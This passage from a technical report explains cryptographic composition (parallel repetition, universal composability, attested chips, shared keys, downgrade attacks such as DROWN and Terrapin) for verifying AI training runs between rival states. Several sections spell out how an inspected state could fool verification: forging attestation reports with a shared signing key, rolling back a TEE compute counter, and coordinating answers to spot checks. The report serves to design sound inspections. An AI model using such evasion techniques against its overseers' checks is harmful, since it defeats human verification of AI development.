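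Parallel repetition can even help the cheater. In another of their protocols, the Verifier challenges the Prover to decrypt a ciphertext and offers to decrypt any one other ciphertext. If k copies run in sequence, a cheater succeeds with probability about (1/2)^k. But in parallel, the cheater can get the Verifier in each copy to decrypt the next copy's challenge, and it almost certainly wins.

These protocols are as artificial as the counterexamples for zero knowledge, but they mean that a designer must check what the Verifier sends before assuming that the chance of successful cheating in an argument falls to e^k.

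### What makes repetition safe again

In each of these attacks, the Verifier's messages contain something the cheater could not have produced alone, such as the opening of a ciphertext. In a public-coin protocol, the Verifier sends only the results of coin tosses. Huang and Kalai (2025) point out in *Parallel Repetition for Post-Quantum Arguments* that such messages from other copies do not help a cheater, because it could have tossed the coins itself.

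Håstad, Pass and colleagues used this idea in *An Efficient Parallel Repetition Theorem* to prove that parallel repetition reduces the error exponentially for every public-coin argument. Suppose a cheater beats k copies too often. Someone who wants to cheat in a single copy can run that cheater privately, put the real Verifier in a randomly chosen position, and play the other k − 1 Verifiers. Before each answer, they try random continuations until every copy accepts in one of them, then send the answer from that continuation. This requires imitating the real Verifier's future messages, which is easy in a public-coin argument because they are coin tosses. The theorem also covers a cheater who interleaves the copies in any order. Huang and Kalai extended the public-coin result to cheaters with quantum computers, though the guaranteed rate of error reduction is slower.

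For protocols in which the Verifier keeps secrets, Haitner's *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument* proposed having the Verifier halt and accept with probability 1/(2m) in each of the m rounds. These early acceptances help the cheater and can raise a single-copy error of 1/2 to as much as 3/4. But they also disrupt the exchange of safes, because a copy that halts before step 3 never reveals the bit that the other copies need. *A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially Simulatable Interactive Arguments* (Berman, Haitner and Tsfadia, 2021) calculates that with n copies, each halting with probability 1/2 per round, the 1997 attack still works with probability at most about 2^(−n/4).

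Random halting requires extra copies. For a ten-round protocol with an error of 1/2, reaching an error of one in a trillion takes 40 copies if the protocol is public-coin. With random halting, and leaving constant factors aside, it takes 800,000 copies under Haitner's original bound and 400 under the bound of Berman and colleagues. Berman and colleagues also prove that random halting cannot do better than their bound in general.

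Another repair brings the error back to e^k by having the Verifier encrypt its messages with homomorphic encryption. This lets the Prover compute its replies without decrypting anything, so a cheater can no longer read in one copy what it needs in another. Brakerski, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tight Post-Quantum Parallel Repetition for Private-Coin Arguments* that k copies then have an error of e^k plus a negligible amount, even against quantum cheaters. Berman and colleagues considered this approach highly impractical because the parties must carry out every step of the protocol under encryption.

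The result of Brakerski and colleagues also covers a Verifier that tolerates some failures, which inspectors may need if honest hardware sometimes gives a wrong answer. The error is then the chance of getting at least the required number of passes in independent trials that each pass with probability e. If 36 passes out of 40 are enough and e is 1/2, the error is about one in 11 million.

### Spot checks on a training run

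In the running example, the state proves each of 1,000 training intervals. Suppose this requires too many resources, so the Verifier draws intervals at random and tests only those. The state has committed to all its checkpoints before the draw, and 50 of the 1,000 intervals are false.

If the test always exposes a false interval, the state escapes detection on each draw with probability 0.95, and on all n draws with probability 0.95^n. If a false interval passes the test half the time, the state escapes each draw with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975, and n independent tests with probability 0.975^n. But if the test has the weakness of the 1997 protocol, and the state can arrange for all the false intervals drawn to pass together or fail together, the state always escapes when none of the n draws is a false interval and escapes half the time otherwise. Its total probability of escape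 is then 1/2 + 1/2 × 0.95^n.

| Intervals drawn | Perfect test | Test with error 1/2, independent | Test with error 1/2, coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 60% | 68% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 8% | 50.3% |
| 300 | 0.00002% | 0.05% | 50.0% |

Increasing the number of draws from 100 to 300 cuts the state's chance of escape from 8 per cent to 0.05 per cent if the tests are independent, but barely reduces it if they are coordinated.

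A Verifier that sends only random interval numbers and random challenges is running a public-coin protocol, so the state cannot coordinate its answers in this way. The risk arises when the Verifier's equipment decrypts, signs or reveals something partway through a test. In that case, the inspectorate could run the tests one after another. At one minute per test, 100 tests take less than two hours, which may well be easier than any of the cryptographic repairs. Running the tests in sequence does not help against a fault in equipment that they all share. None of these figures hold if the state computes the challenges itself from a hash, because it can then retry in private.

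The table also depends on there being 50 false intervals. If the state needs only one false interval, for example to train briefly on forbidden data, 100 different draws have a 10 per cent chance of including it, so even a perfect test misses it nine times out of ten.

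## What does universal composability guarantee, and at what price?

Repairing a protocol against one bad combination gives little assurance that it will be secure beside the next protocol. Under universal composability (UC), a designer analyses a single run of a protocol, but the definition of security is so strict that the result still holds when the protocol runs beside any number of others, including some that an attacker wrote to break it. Two parties who distrust each other can meet this definition for almost no useful task unless they also trust something outside the protocol.

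### A real world and an ideal one

In *Universally Composable Security*, Canetti (2001) defines security by comparing two worlds.

In the real world, the parties run the protocol, and an adversary controls the dishonest ones and interferes with messages. In the ideal world, each party instead gives its input to an incorruptible trusted party, which returns the results. The trusted party's program, called the ideal functionality, specifies the task. It may include concessions, such as telling the adversary how long a secret message is.

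The ideal world also has an attacker, called the simulator. It can deal only with the trusted party, yet it has to produce everything the real adversary would have seen or sent. The last participant is the environment, which stands for everything else in the system, including other protocols, their attackers, and human users. It chooses the honest parties' inputs, sees their outputs, and exchanges information with the attacker throughout the run. At the end it outputs one bit, its guess about which world it is in.

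A protocol UC-realises the functionality if, for every adversary, there is a simulator such that no efficient environment can tell the real world from the ideal one. That is, the probability that the environment outputs 1 differs between the two worlds by at most a negligible amount. An attacker can then do only damage that it could also do in the ideal world, where the specification limits that damage.

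An older definition, also by Canetti, lets the environment act only before and after the run, and guarantees security when protocols run one at a time. Letting the environment exchange messages with the attacker during the run extends the guarantee to overlapping sessions, but the simulator can no longer rewind, because it cannot undo messages it has already sent to the environment.

### An ideal envelope

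The ideal functionality for a Commitment works like a sealed envelope. The committer gives the trusted party a value, and the trusted party records it and tells the receiver only that a value exists. When the committer asks to open the envelope, the trusted party sends the recorded value to the receiver. In the running example, the state would give the trusted party each of its 1,001 checkpoints in this way.

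This definition rules out the scheme that let State B turn State A's Commitment to m chips into its own Commitment to m + 1. An environment picks m at random, has A commit to it, has B transform A's Commitment, and checks whether B later opens to m + 1. In the real world, B always does. In the ideal world, the simulator must give the trusted party a number on B's behalf before A opens, without knowing anything about m. If m has a million possible values, the simulator guesses right about once in a million tries. The environment can therefore tell the worlds apart, so the scheme is not UC-secure. Canetti and Fischlin point out in *Universally Composable Commitments* that a UC Commitment is non-malleable even towards other commitment protocols, whereas the standard definition of non-malleability considers only copies of the same protocol.

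### The composition theorem

Suppose a designer proves that a large protocol is secure when it uses ideal envelopes, and separately proves that a real commitment protocol UC-realises the envelope. By the composition theorem, the large protocol stays secure when real commitments replace the ideal envelopes. The theorem covers sequential, parallel and concurrent composition as special cases.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some environment can tell whether the verification system of the running example uses a real Commitment or an ideal one. We can then build a second environment that runs the first environment, the training system, the proof generator, the TEE and the log internally, leaving only the Commitment outside. This second environment can distinguish a single real Commitment from an ideal one, which contradicts the Commitment's security proof.

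With many Commitments, the argument replaces them one at a time and adds up the differences. If no environment can detect any single replacement with an advantage above 2^−100, then no environment can detect the replacement of all 1,001 with an advantage above about 2^−90.

The argument requires that the rest of the system use the Commitment only through its official inputs and outputs. Otherwise, the second environment could not imitate the rest of the system on its own. Shared keys and shared parameters violate this condition.

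The theorem also preserves any flaws in the specifications. The throwaway-dataset cheat in the running example would still work with ideal commitments, ideal proofs and ideal attestation, because nothing in their three specifications ties them to the same data. To exclude the cheat, a designer would have to write one functionality for the whole system, which accepts a checkpoint only if the filter processed the data behind it, and then prove that the combined protocol realises this functionality. The sealed-envelope model of a commitment would not be enough, because an envelope can only be shut or opened, and the state has to prove properties of checkpoints without revealing them.

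### Why two parties need outside help

Canetti and Fischlin proved that no protocol between only a committer and a receiver can UC-realise the envelope, even with perfectly authenticated communication. The simulator would have to read the hidden value from a dishonest committer's Commitment, because it must give the trusted party a value at that moment. It would also have to produce a fake Commitment for an honest committer that it can later open to any value, because it does not yet know the real one.

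The first ability alone makes the protocol insecure. Suppose a simulator can read a committed bit by exchanging messages with the committer. It cannot rewind and has no secret information, so anyone can run it. A dishonest receiver can therefore run it against an honest committer and learn the bit almost every time. In the ideal world, a receiver can only guess and is right half the time, so the protocol fails to hide the bit.

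Canetti (2007) notes in the survey *Obtaining Universally Composable Security* that the same holds for zero-knowledge proofs and joint coin tossing. These tasks are also complete, meaning a UC protocol for any one of them is enough to build UC protocols for practically everything else, so the parties need outside help with only one of them.

According to Kidron and Lindell (2010), UC protocols exist for every task if most participants are honest or if there is a trusted setup. Two rival states have no honest majority between them. They could create one by adding servers in neutral countries that take part in the protocol without inputs of their own, provided most of those servers stay honest.

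### Where the trust goes

The most common setup is a common reference string (CRS). In the ideal world the simulator generates the string itself, so it can keep a trapdoor, a secret that lets it do things other parties can't. Canetti and Fischlin's commitment protocol uses a CRS that contains a public encryption key and two functions, f₀ and f₁. Without the trapdoor, nobody can find an input to each function that gives the same output.

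1. To commit to a bit b, the committer picks a random r and sends f_b(r).
2. It also sends two ciphertexts, one for each possible bit. The one for b contains r, and the other contains 0. Both include the name of the session.
3. To open, it reveals b, r and the randomness behind the ciphertext for b.

The simulator holds the decryption key, so it can read the committed bit by checking which ciphertext contains a matching r. It also holds the trapdoor for the functions, so it can find r₀ and r₁ with f₀(r₀) = f₁(r₁), encrypt both, and later open the commitment to either bit. Both abilities, which were impossible without setup, come from secrets that nobody has in the real world.

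Anyone who has the trapdoor for the functions can open a commitment to a different value. A state that helped generate the string and kept the trapdoor could therefore commit to one checkpoint and open another. Canetti's survey warns that whoever produces the string can completely undermine security without being detected, and later failures of setup ceremonies show that this is a practical concern.

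The protocol also commits to only one bit at a time. A one-terabyte checkpoint has 8 trillion bits, so a state would more likely commit to the checkpoint's 256-bit digest. The link between digest and checkpoint would then depend on the hash function, which the UC proof for the commitment does not cover.

The survey compares several alternatives to a CRS:

| Setup | What the parties have to trust |
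|---|---|
| Registered keys | Each party trusts its own registration server to keep its key secret, and trusts the other servers only to check that keys are well formed |
| A string measured from nature or markets | The source is unpredictable enough, and an efficient process with a short description generates it |
| Timing | Messages arrive within a known limit and clocks drift only a little while the parties generate a string |
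| Signing cards | The cards are tamper-proof and never release their keys |

The timing assumption may suit rival states best. In the simplest protocol, each state sends a random string at an agreed moment, and the CRS is the bitwise XOR of the two strings. This works only if neither state can see the other's string before sending its own, but a more elaborate protocol tolerates looser timing. The timing assumption is no longer needed once the CRS has been generated.

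### Shared setup reopens the problem

In plain UC, each protocol run has its own setup. Canetti and Fischlin's simpler commitment protocol needs a fresh reference string for every Commitment, so the running example would need 1,001 strings for the checkpoints alone. If two Commitments use the same string, they become malleable again. The protocol described above can securely use one string for many Commitments, but its proof does not cover other protocols that use the string differently.

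Canetti and Tal Rabin extended the theory in 2003 with joint-state UC, which lets a designer analyse several sessions separately even when they share a key or a public string. But the designer must know in advance which sessions will share the setup and build them to do so. A treaty could list those sessions, but it could not easily stop a state from running another protocol with the same public string.

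Canetti, Dodis and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Composable Security with Global Setup*, show that deniability, for example, can be lost even when every protocol involved has a UC proof. Suppose State A proves to State B in zero knowledge, and in confidence, that an undeclared data centre stays below an agreed limit. In the ideal world, B learns only that the statement is true. If B passes this on to State C, C has only B's word for it, because B could have invented the whole exchange.

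Now A uses a UC-secure proof with a published reference string. The security proof relies on a simulator that generates its own string with a trapdoor, then uses the trapdoor to fabricate a convincing transcript. Nobody has the trapdoor for the published string, so nobody can fabricate a transcript for it. B can therefore show C the transcript of A's proof as evidence that A took part. The ideal functionality would not have given B this evidence. The UC proof does not rule this out because its environment never has direct access to the string.

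Some treaties will want proofs that third parties can check. The point is that the specification promised one thing and the protocol delivered another.

Canetti and colleagues repaired the definition with global UC, which puts the setup in both worlds and lets the environment read it. The simulator can no longer choose the string, so the earlier impossibility result applies again. A dishonest receiver can read the same public string as the simulator and run the simulator's program to extract the committed bit. No setup that only publishes information avoids this, not even a public random oracle (an idealised hash function that everyone can query).

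The setup must therefore give parties something private. In one solution, each party registers a public key once, in a way that guarantees it can obtain the matching secret key. In another, the augmented CRS, an authority publishes a string and gives any party that asks a secret key tied to that party's name. Honest parties never need to ask for theirs. The simulator uses only the keys of dishonest parties, which do not let it break anyone else's security. In the protocol Canetti and colleagues built on this setup, leaking the authority's master secret does not harm commitments already completed.

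Global UC was difficult to use and partly underspecified. Most proofs relied on a simplified version, and Badertscher, Canetti and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Composition with Global Subroutines*, found that this version had no fully consistent composition theorem. They moved the treatment back into plain UC by wrapping one run of a protocol, together with the shared setup it uses, in an outer protocol that satisfies the original theorem's conditions. A designer can again analyse a single run with the shared component and draw conclusions about a system in which many runs share that component.

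### Replacing an ideal log with a real one

A designer might analyse the running example with an ideal public log, then replace it with a real one that a separate proof shows to be at least as secure. The composition theorems above do not justify this replacement when other protocols also use the log. Badertscher, Hesse and Zikas show in *On the (Ir)Replaceability of Global Setups* that it can fail because the real log is more secure than the ideal one.

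In one of their examples, a party sorts its entries by size before submitting them to a ledger, although the specification calls for alphabetical order. But the ideal ledger lets an attacker reorder entries before they become permanent. The simulator uses this power to put the alphabetical list in order of size, so the two worlds look the same and the security proof succeeds. With a real ledger that forbids reordering, the environment can tell the two worlds apart by the order of the entries, whatever the simulator does.

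That specification is odd, and the guarantee was empty from the start. The other example is closer to ordinary practice. A user encrypts a message, stores the ciphertext in a public repository and also sends it to recipients. The simulator copies the ciphertext from the repository. If the repository instead reveals only the ciphertext's length, the simulator has to invent a ciphertext without knowing the message. When the attacker later seizes the user's key and decrypts this ciphertext, they get the wrong message. The protocol no longer meets its specification, even though the only change was to hide more from the attacker.

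Badertscher and colleagues also give conditions under which the replacement is safe. The easiest condition to check is that the simulator uses the ledger only as an honest user could, by reading it and submitting entries. A designer of an AI verification system could adopt this as a rule from the start. Otherwise, the real ledger must preserve every power the simulator needs over the ideal ledger.

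### Attestation as a shared setup

A chip that signs attestations is also a global setup, because every program and every customer relies on the same manufacturer's key. In *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, Pass, Shi and Tramèr model such a chip as an ideal functionality that runs any program in perfect isolation and signs the program together with its output.

Even with such a chip, which seems to be exactly the trusted party that UC protocols imitate, some tasks remain impossible in UC. Pass and colleagues prove that general two-party computation, in which two parties compute any function of their secret inputs, is possible in UC if both parties have a chip but impossible if only one does. The simulator lacks the manufacturer's signing key, so it cannot alter what the chip signs. Where UC protocols do exist, they rely on backdoors in the chip's program that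 the simulator can use but real attackers cannot.

The one-sided case is the natural one for AI verification, since the state's data centre is full of attesting chips and the inspectors bring ordinary laptops. The theorem still allows some narrower tasks, such as fair coin flipping, which needs only one processor. But inspectors who want to combine their own secrets with the state's would need a processor on their side or a further setup. Pass and colleagues show that an augmented CRS is enough, and the cryptographic work then does not grow with the length of the program.

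A weaker chip, which leaks all the secrets inside it except its signing key and still signs honestly, is also enough for UC commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. This is encouraging for inspections, because most of the secrets in a state's own data centre belong to that state. The Verifier still needs the state to be unable to extract the signing key, which is an assumption of the weaker model.

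Real chips have another weakness that the model of Pass and colleagues leaves out. They protect a running program's memory, but the machine's owner controls the disk where the program saves its state. *Steel*, by Bhatotia, Kohlweiss and colleagues, models this by letting the owner restart a program from any earlier saved state (rollback) or run several continuations of the same state (forking). The paper's protocol, also called Steel, lets authorised users compute on encrypted data and keeps state from one computation to the next. It is UC-secure with the ideal chip but insecure with a chip that allows rollback and forking.

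Suppose the TEE in the running example also counted the computation used for training, to enforce a cap. The state could save a copy of the program when the counter was at 10 per cent of the cap, train until it reached 90 per cent, and then restore the saved copy, which would return the counter to 10 per cent. Every attestation would still carry a genuine signature. A hardware counter that only goes up would expose this, but Bhatotia and colleagues report that such counters are too slow for most applications and wear out quickly. Other proposals spread the counter over several machines, which then have to trust one another.

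In *AGATE*, Martinico and Kohlweiss doubt that any existing chip meets the original ideal model. They replace that model with one that has three adjustable parts: the features a program can use, the attacks the owner can mount, and the information an attestation contains. A designer can then prove a protocol secure against a stated list of attacks. They also show how to build a stronger chip, within the model, from a weaker one plus a protocol that supplies what is missing, and they sketch this for rollback attacks using trusted storage. The list of attacks would itself be useful for a treaty, because both sides could compare it with what their laboratories can do to the chip.

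### Which proof systems have UC proofs

Most proof systems in wide use are SNARKs, which produce a short proof that a Verifier can check quickly without interaction. For years they had only stand-alone security proofs, but several now have UC proofs that required no major changes to the systems. These UC proofs all rely on idealised models.

- *The Brave New World of Global Generic Groups and UC-Secure Zero-Overhead SNARKs* (2024) establishes UC security for Groth16 without significant overhead. It uses a generic group model, in which an attacker can combine the elements of a mathematical group but cannot exploit how a computer represents them.
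- Anthoine, Fiore and Pancholi (2026), in *What a Wonderful World*, prove it for unmodified Plonk and Marlin. Their algebraic group model requires that whenever an attacker outputs a group element, it also shows how it computed that element from the ones it received.
- Chiesa and Fenzi (2024), in *zkSNARKs in the ROM with Unconditional UC-Security*, work with random oracles and need no unproved assumption beyond that idealisation. Fenzi names two constructions that the result covers, one by Silvio Micali and one known as BCS, which turn longer proofs into short ones by hashing.

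According to *Universally composable SNARKs with transparent setup without programmable random oracle*, a single-message proof cannot be UC-secure if its only setup is a global random oracle whose answers the simulator cannot choose. The oracle idealises a hash function, and a real hash function is public and fixed, so nobody can choose its answers. Successful security proofs give the simulator extra power or weaken the ideal functionality.

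### Is the definition too strict?

Many practitioners prefer stand-alone proofs. *The Brave New World of Global Generic Groups and UC-Secure Zero-Overhead SNARKs* attributes this to the overhead that UC security usually adds. UC proofs are also hard to write. Patrignani, Wahby and Künnemann (2019), in *Universal Composability is Secure Compilation*, recall that researchers needed years and several failed attempts to prove UC results for tasks as basic as digital signatures. This complexity has led others to look for ways to mechanise the proofs. A protocol can also fail to meet the UC definition because no simulator exists for it, even if nobody knows how to attack it.

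Canetti replies in the 2007 survey that relaxing the definition has drawbacks too. A notion of security that parties can achieve without setup either gives up general composability or is too weak to guarantee even ordinary stand-alone security. Useful compromises exist. In *Adaptive Hardness and Composable Security in the Plain Model from Standard Assumptions*, Canetti, Lin and Pass need no trusted setup beyond authenticated channels, and their notion still holds under composition, but they allow the simulator far more computing power than any real attacker has. An attack may then reveal results that would otherwise take an enormous computation to produce, which is a problem if another part of the system relies on that computation being infeasible.

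Overhead is a much weaker objection now that Groth16, Plonk and Marlin have been proved UC-secure with little or no modification. UC's strictness also seems appropriate between rival states, because the environment in Canetti's definition may run hostile protocols designed to interfere with the one under analysis, and a state that owns the data centre can do the same. The older, weaker definition would be enough if a treaty fixed the list of protocols and the equipment forced them to run one at a time.

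The objection that UC is too idealised is harder to answer, especially for hardware. The state under inspection has a laboratory and enough time alone with the chip to attack it, whereas attacking the idealised groups and hash functions would require new mathematics or a careless design.

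## What goes wrong when components share keys or old versions stay accepted?

Composition theorems let a designer analyse parts separately as long as the parts share no secrets. But engineers often give several parts the same key, because installing, certifying and guarding each key costs money. Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner (1998), in *Protocol Interactions and the Chosen Protocol Attack*, describe how an attacker can exploit this by writing a new protocol that uses the same key as an existing one. Each protocol is strong on its own, but the attacker can use messages from the new one to break the old one. They can write such a protocol against any existing one, provided that the two share a secret.

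On the internet, the attacker has to persuade someone to adopt the new protocol. This would be easier in arms control, because the states under inspection also negotiate the procedures. One of them could propose an extra check, and security reviewers who examined only that check would find nothing wrong.

### One key, three kinds of message

Suppose that a chip in the running example holds a single signing key, and that the state cannot extract it (which is itself a strong assumption). The chip uses the key for three kinds of message, each 64 bytes long:

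| Message | First 32 bytes | Last 32 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation report | Digest of the loaded code | The Verifier's challenge |
| Log head | Digest covering all entries | Number of entries and time |
| Commitment opening | The committed value | The random value that hid it |

Before the chip signs an opening, it checks that the opening matches a Commitment the state made earlier. The state can still cheat:

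1. The Verifier sends a challenge N and expects a report that the approved program, whose digest is D, is running.
2. The state makes a Commitment to the value D and uses N as the random value that hides it.
3. The state asks the chip to open this Commitment. The opening is correct, so the chip signs D followed by N.
4. The state sends these 64 bytes and the signature to the Verifier as an attestation report.

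The Verifier sees the approved digest, its own fresh challenge and a valid signature, although the approved program never ran.

The state can forge log heads too. Many logs compute their digest by hashing two other digests placed side by side. The state can write two digests of its choice into a 64-byte file and load the file as if it were a program. The chip hashes the file and signs the result, along with a "challenge" chosen to look like an entry count and a time. The state then has a signed head for a history that the log software would not have signed.

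### Keeping the messages apart

With separate keys, the key for attestation never signs an opening. But three keys for each of 10,000 chips make 30,000 keys to certify, track and revoke. The Verifier also has to know which key serves which purpose. A standard certificate can state a broad purpose, such as code signing or email protection, but not the protocol that the key is for (Brinkmann, Dresen and colleagues, 2021, *ALPACA*). If the Verifier accepts any key certified for the chip, separate keys don't prevent the cheat.

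Domain separation labels every message with its purpose before the chip signs it. The label adds only a few bytes, but every program that uses the key has to follow the rule, including programs written before the rule existed. An old, unlabelled format is dangerous if its messages can begin with the same bytes as a label. Smyslov and Patton avoid this problem in *Downgrade Prevention for the Internet Key Exchange Protocol Version 2 (IKEv2)*, a proposed extension to IKEv2, which sets up keys for private networks. The new signed messages begin with eight zero bytes, while the old ones begin with an identifier that can never be zero, so no message fits both formats.

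A trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip found in most PCs, can enforce such a rule in hardware. Its restricted signing keys sign only data that the TPM has generated or hashed itself. The TPM's own reports begin with four fixed bytes, and it will not use a restricted key to sign outside data that begins with those bytes. Even an operator who controls all the software on the machine therefore cannot pass off other data as a report. But outside data has to pass through the chip, which is slow. The rule also doesn't separate different kinds of outside data from each other, so log heads and commitment openings still need labels.

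Labels add very little overhead, so there is little reason to leave them out of a treaty. But if the inspected state writes the software that applies them, the Verifier also needs a hardware rule or a separate attestation key.

### DROWN

The best-documented case of a shared key causing harm involves TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and SSLv2, its predecessor from the 1990s. *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) found that attackers could decrypt modern TLS sessions by using servers that still accepted SSLv2, as 17 per cent of web servers offering encryption did. Leaving SSLv2 enabled had seemed harmless because it was so weak that most modern browsers and other clients did not support it.

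In one common way of starting a TLS session, the browser chooses a secret, pads it to a fixed format and encrypts it with the server's RSA public key. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to decrypt such a message by sending the server altered copies and learning which ones had the right format. RSA lets an attacker multiply the encrypted message by a chosen number without decrypting it, and each altered copy with the right format narrows the range in which the message can lie. TLS servers therefore hide whether the format was right by continuing with a random secret when it was wrong. The session then fails later because the attacker doesn't know the secret.

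SSLv2 servers do the same, but they send a message encrypted with the secret before the client has shown that it knows the secret. Because of old export rules, SSLv2 also allows secrets of only 40 bits. To test a ciphertext, the attacker can search all 2^40 possible secrets for the one that decrypts the server's reply, and then send the ciphertext again. The same secret will decrypt the new reply if the ciphertext's format was right, but not if it was wrong, because the server then generates a different fake secret each time.

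TLS secrets are longer than SSLv2 secrets, so the attacker first has to turn a captured TLS ciphertext into one that SSLv2 accepts. Multiplying the hidden message by 7/8, for example, works about once in 7,774 tries. An attacker who records 1,000 TLS sessions can expect to decrypt one using about 40,000 connections to the SSLv2 server and 2^50 steps of computation. Aviram and colleagues did this in under eight hours for $440 of rented computing. On servers with a particular bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, the attack took less than a minute on one processor core.

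The SSLv2 server need not be the one under attack. Any server with the same key will do, and key sharing greatly increased the number of exposed servers:

| Servers scanned in 2016 | Accepted SSLv2 | Exposed, counting shared keys |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 17% | 33% |
| Web, with a certificate that browsers trust | 10% | 22% |
| Email collection (POP3, port 110) | 10% | 42% |
| Email sending (SMTPS), with a certificate that browsers trust | 2% | 58% |

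An inspector who checked one of these exposed servers for obsolete protocols might well have found none, because the weakness was on another machine.

### When signing and encryption may share a key

Attackers could also use DROWN to forge signatures. An RSA server decrypts a ciphertext c by computing c^d mod N, where d is its private key, and signs a padded digest h by computing h^d mod N. An attacker who can get the server to decrypt h therefore has a signature on h. Aviram and colleagues worked out what this would take against QUIC, a web protocol from Google in which a server signed its connection settings once and then reused them. One forged signature would have let an attacker impersonate the server indefinitely. Against an ordinary SSLv2 server, the forgery would have required about 34 million connections and $9.5 million of rented computing, which most states could afford.

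Sharing a key can be safe. Haber and Pinkas proved in 2001 that a number of encryption and signature schemes remain secure when they use the same or related keys. Such proofs give the attacker more help than usual, by letting someone trying to forge a signature request decryptions and someone trying to decrypt a message request signatures. *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar approach for protocols that share a signing key, in which the attacker may request any extra signatures that would not break the protocol outright.

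These proofs apply to specific pairs of schemes and don't cover anything added to the system later. In their theorems about TLS, Bhargavan and colleagues assume that each RSA key is used for either signing or encryption, not both. Treaty parties who expect to add new tools would do well to adopt the same rule.

### ALPACA

Two services can endanger each other even without a common key, if the client accepts the certificate of one as proof of the other's identity. Many organisations use a certificate that covers every name ending in, say, bank.com. TLS checks the name on the certificate but does not tie the connection to a particular service, such as web pages, email or file transfer. Brinkmann and colleagues describe an attacker who controls part of the network and has lured the victim to a malicious web page:

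1. The page makes the victim's browser send a request to www.bank.com, with a script hidden inside.
2. The attacker diverts the encrypted connection to the file server at ftp.bank.com.
3. The file server presents a certificate that also covers the website, and the browser accepts it.
4. The file server cannot interpret the request and quotes parts of it in an error message. Some browsers find the script there and run it as if the bank had sent it.

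In other variants, the file server stores the victim's login cookie where the attacker can read it, or delivers a file the attacker planted. Brinkmann and colleagues found 1.4 million web servers that shared a compatible certificate with an email or file server. For 114,000 of these, the other server ran software that the researchers had exploited in the laboratory. They point out that the components all work as expected, and that the breach arises only because the attacker can recombine them.

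TLS already had an extension, ALPN, that lets a browser list the protocols it will use. The standard requires a server that supports none of them to end the connection. But the designers had intended ALPN as a convenience, and many email and file servers ignored it. Labels in an AI verification system would be just as useless if the receiving equipment accepted wrong ones. Inspectors could test this by sending mislabelled messages.

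### Forcing two parties back to a weak version

DROWN works even when the victim refuses to use the old protocol. In a downgrade attack, by contrast, the attacker manipulates the start of a session so that the parties themselves choose a weak option. Bhargavan's *no more downgrades* lists five such attacks on TLS between December 2014 and January 2016, including POODLE, FREAK, Logjam and SLOTH. FREAK worked because some clients accepted weak export-grade RSA keys that they had never offered to use. Logjam exploited the design of TLS itself.

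Logjam targets the Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which two parties agree on a secret by sending each other public values from a mathematical group. The exchange is secure only if the group is large. An attacker on the network changes the browser's opening message to request an export-grade exchange. The server replies with a 512-bit group and signs it. The signature covers the group but not whether the exchange is export-grade, so the browser treats the reply as an ordinary exchange with a small group.

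TLS checks for such tampering at the end of the opening phase, when each side sends an authentication code computed over all the messages so far. But the key for this code comes from the exchange that the attacker has just weakened. After a week of calculations for one 512-bit group, Adrian, Halderman and colleagues could break any exchange in that group in about a minute and forge the codes. Of the vulnerable servers, 82 per cent used the same group. The attack worked against 8.4 per cent of the million most popular websites with encryption.

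Bhargavan and colleagues defined the missing property. Each party has a configuration, which lists the versions and algorithms it accepts in order of preference. A function called Nego takes both configurations and returns the mode the parties would choose if nobody interfered. A protocol is downgrade secure if two parties who complete a session with each other always end up in that mode, whatever an attacker on the network does. The guarantee covers only configurations that meet stated conditions, such as strong signature algorithms. Where it holds, a weak mode the parties would never choose on their own does no harm. But if both parties accept a completely broken mode, no cryptographic method can stop an attacker from forcing it on them.

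TLS up to version 1.2 does not meet this definition. SSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely, meets it when both sides authenticate with public keys, because both sign all the messages that determine the mode. In TLS 1.3, the server signs the full transcript of the handshake so far, so changing the list of options invalidates the signature.

An attacker could still have forced the parties back to TLS 1.2. Bhargavan and colleagues worked with the designers of TLS 1.3 to prevent this, using a random number from the server that the old signature already covers. A server that supports TLS 1.3 now writes its highest version into that number, even when it runs an older version. An upgraded browser detects that a newer version was available and ends the session. Older browsers treat the value as an ordinary random number, so they can still connect.

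Smyslov and Patton's extension is meant to close a similar gap in IKEv2. Each side signs the opening message it sent, but not the one it received. To exploit this, an attacker must break a weak key exchange in real time and hold the long-term key of one party, or of someone else that party trusts. Smyslov and Patton consider the attack more relevant now because old and new algorithms will coexist while networks move to ones that resist quantum computers.

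### Terrapin

In SSH, each side counts the messages it sends and receives. Once encryption begins, the count goes into the authentication code of every message, so a deleted message should cause a mismatch. Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk (2023), in *Terrapin Attack*, found a way around this:

1. Before encryption begins, the attacker inserts a harmless message that tells the client to ignore it. The client's count is now one too high. The server's signature covers only a fixed list of opening messages, so it does not reveal the insertion.
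2. Encryption begins, and SSH does not reset the counts.
3. The attacker deletes the server's first encrypted message. The counts match again, and neither side notices.

The deleted message can be the server's list of extensions. Without it, the client may wrongly treat the server as lacking support for newer signature algorithms, or it may switch off a defence against keystroke timing analysis. In an internet-wide scan, 71.6 per cent of SSH servers supported a vulnerable encryption mode and 63.2 per cent preferred one.

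The proof that SSH resists downgrade attacks covered the choice of algorithms in the opening phase, but not the extension list, which is sent later inside the encrypted channel. Separate proofs covered that channel, but they assumed that the sender's and receiver's message counts both start at zero there. The Terrapin attack works because SSH carries the counts over from the opening phase.

The vulnerable modes were not the oldest ones. Developers had added them in 2012 and 2013, partly to fix earlier weaknesses. Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann (2026), in *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH*, asked whether the modes that had escaped the attack were actually secure. They analysed attackers who can manipulate the counts and who also see only encrypted messages, know the contents, or choose the contents:

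| Encryption mode | Sees encrypted messages | Knows contents | Chooses contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaCha20-Poly1305 | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Encrypt-then-MAC | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Encrypt-and-MAC with CTR | Secure | Broken | Broken |
| Encrypt-and-MAC with CBC | Secure | Secure | Broken |
| AES-GCM | Secure | Secure | Secure |

Replacing old components is therefore not enough. Each replacement needs a fresh analysis together with the parts that remain.

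### An agreement that lasts decades

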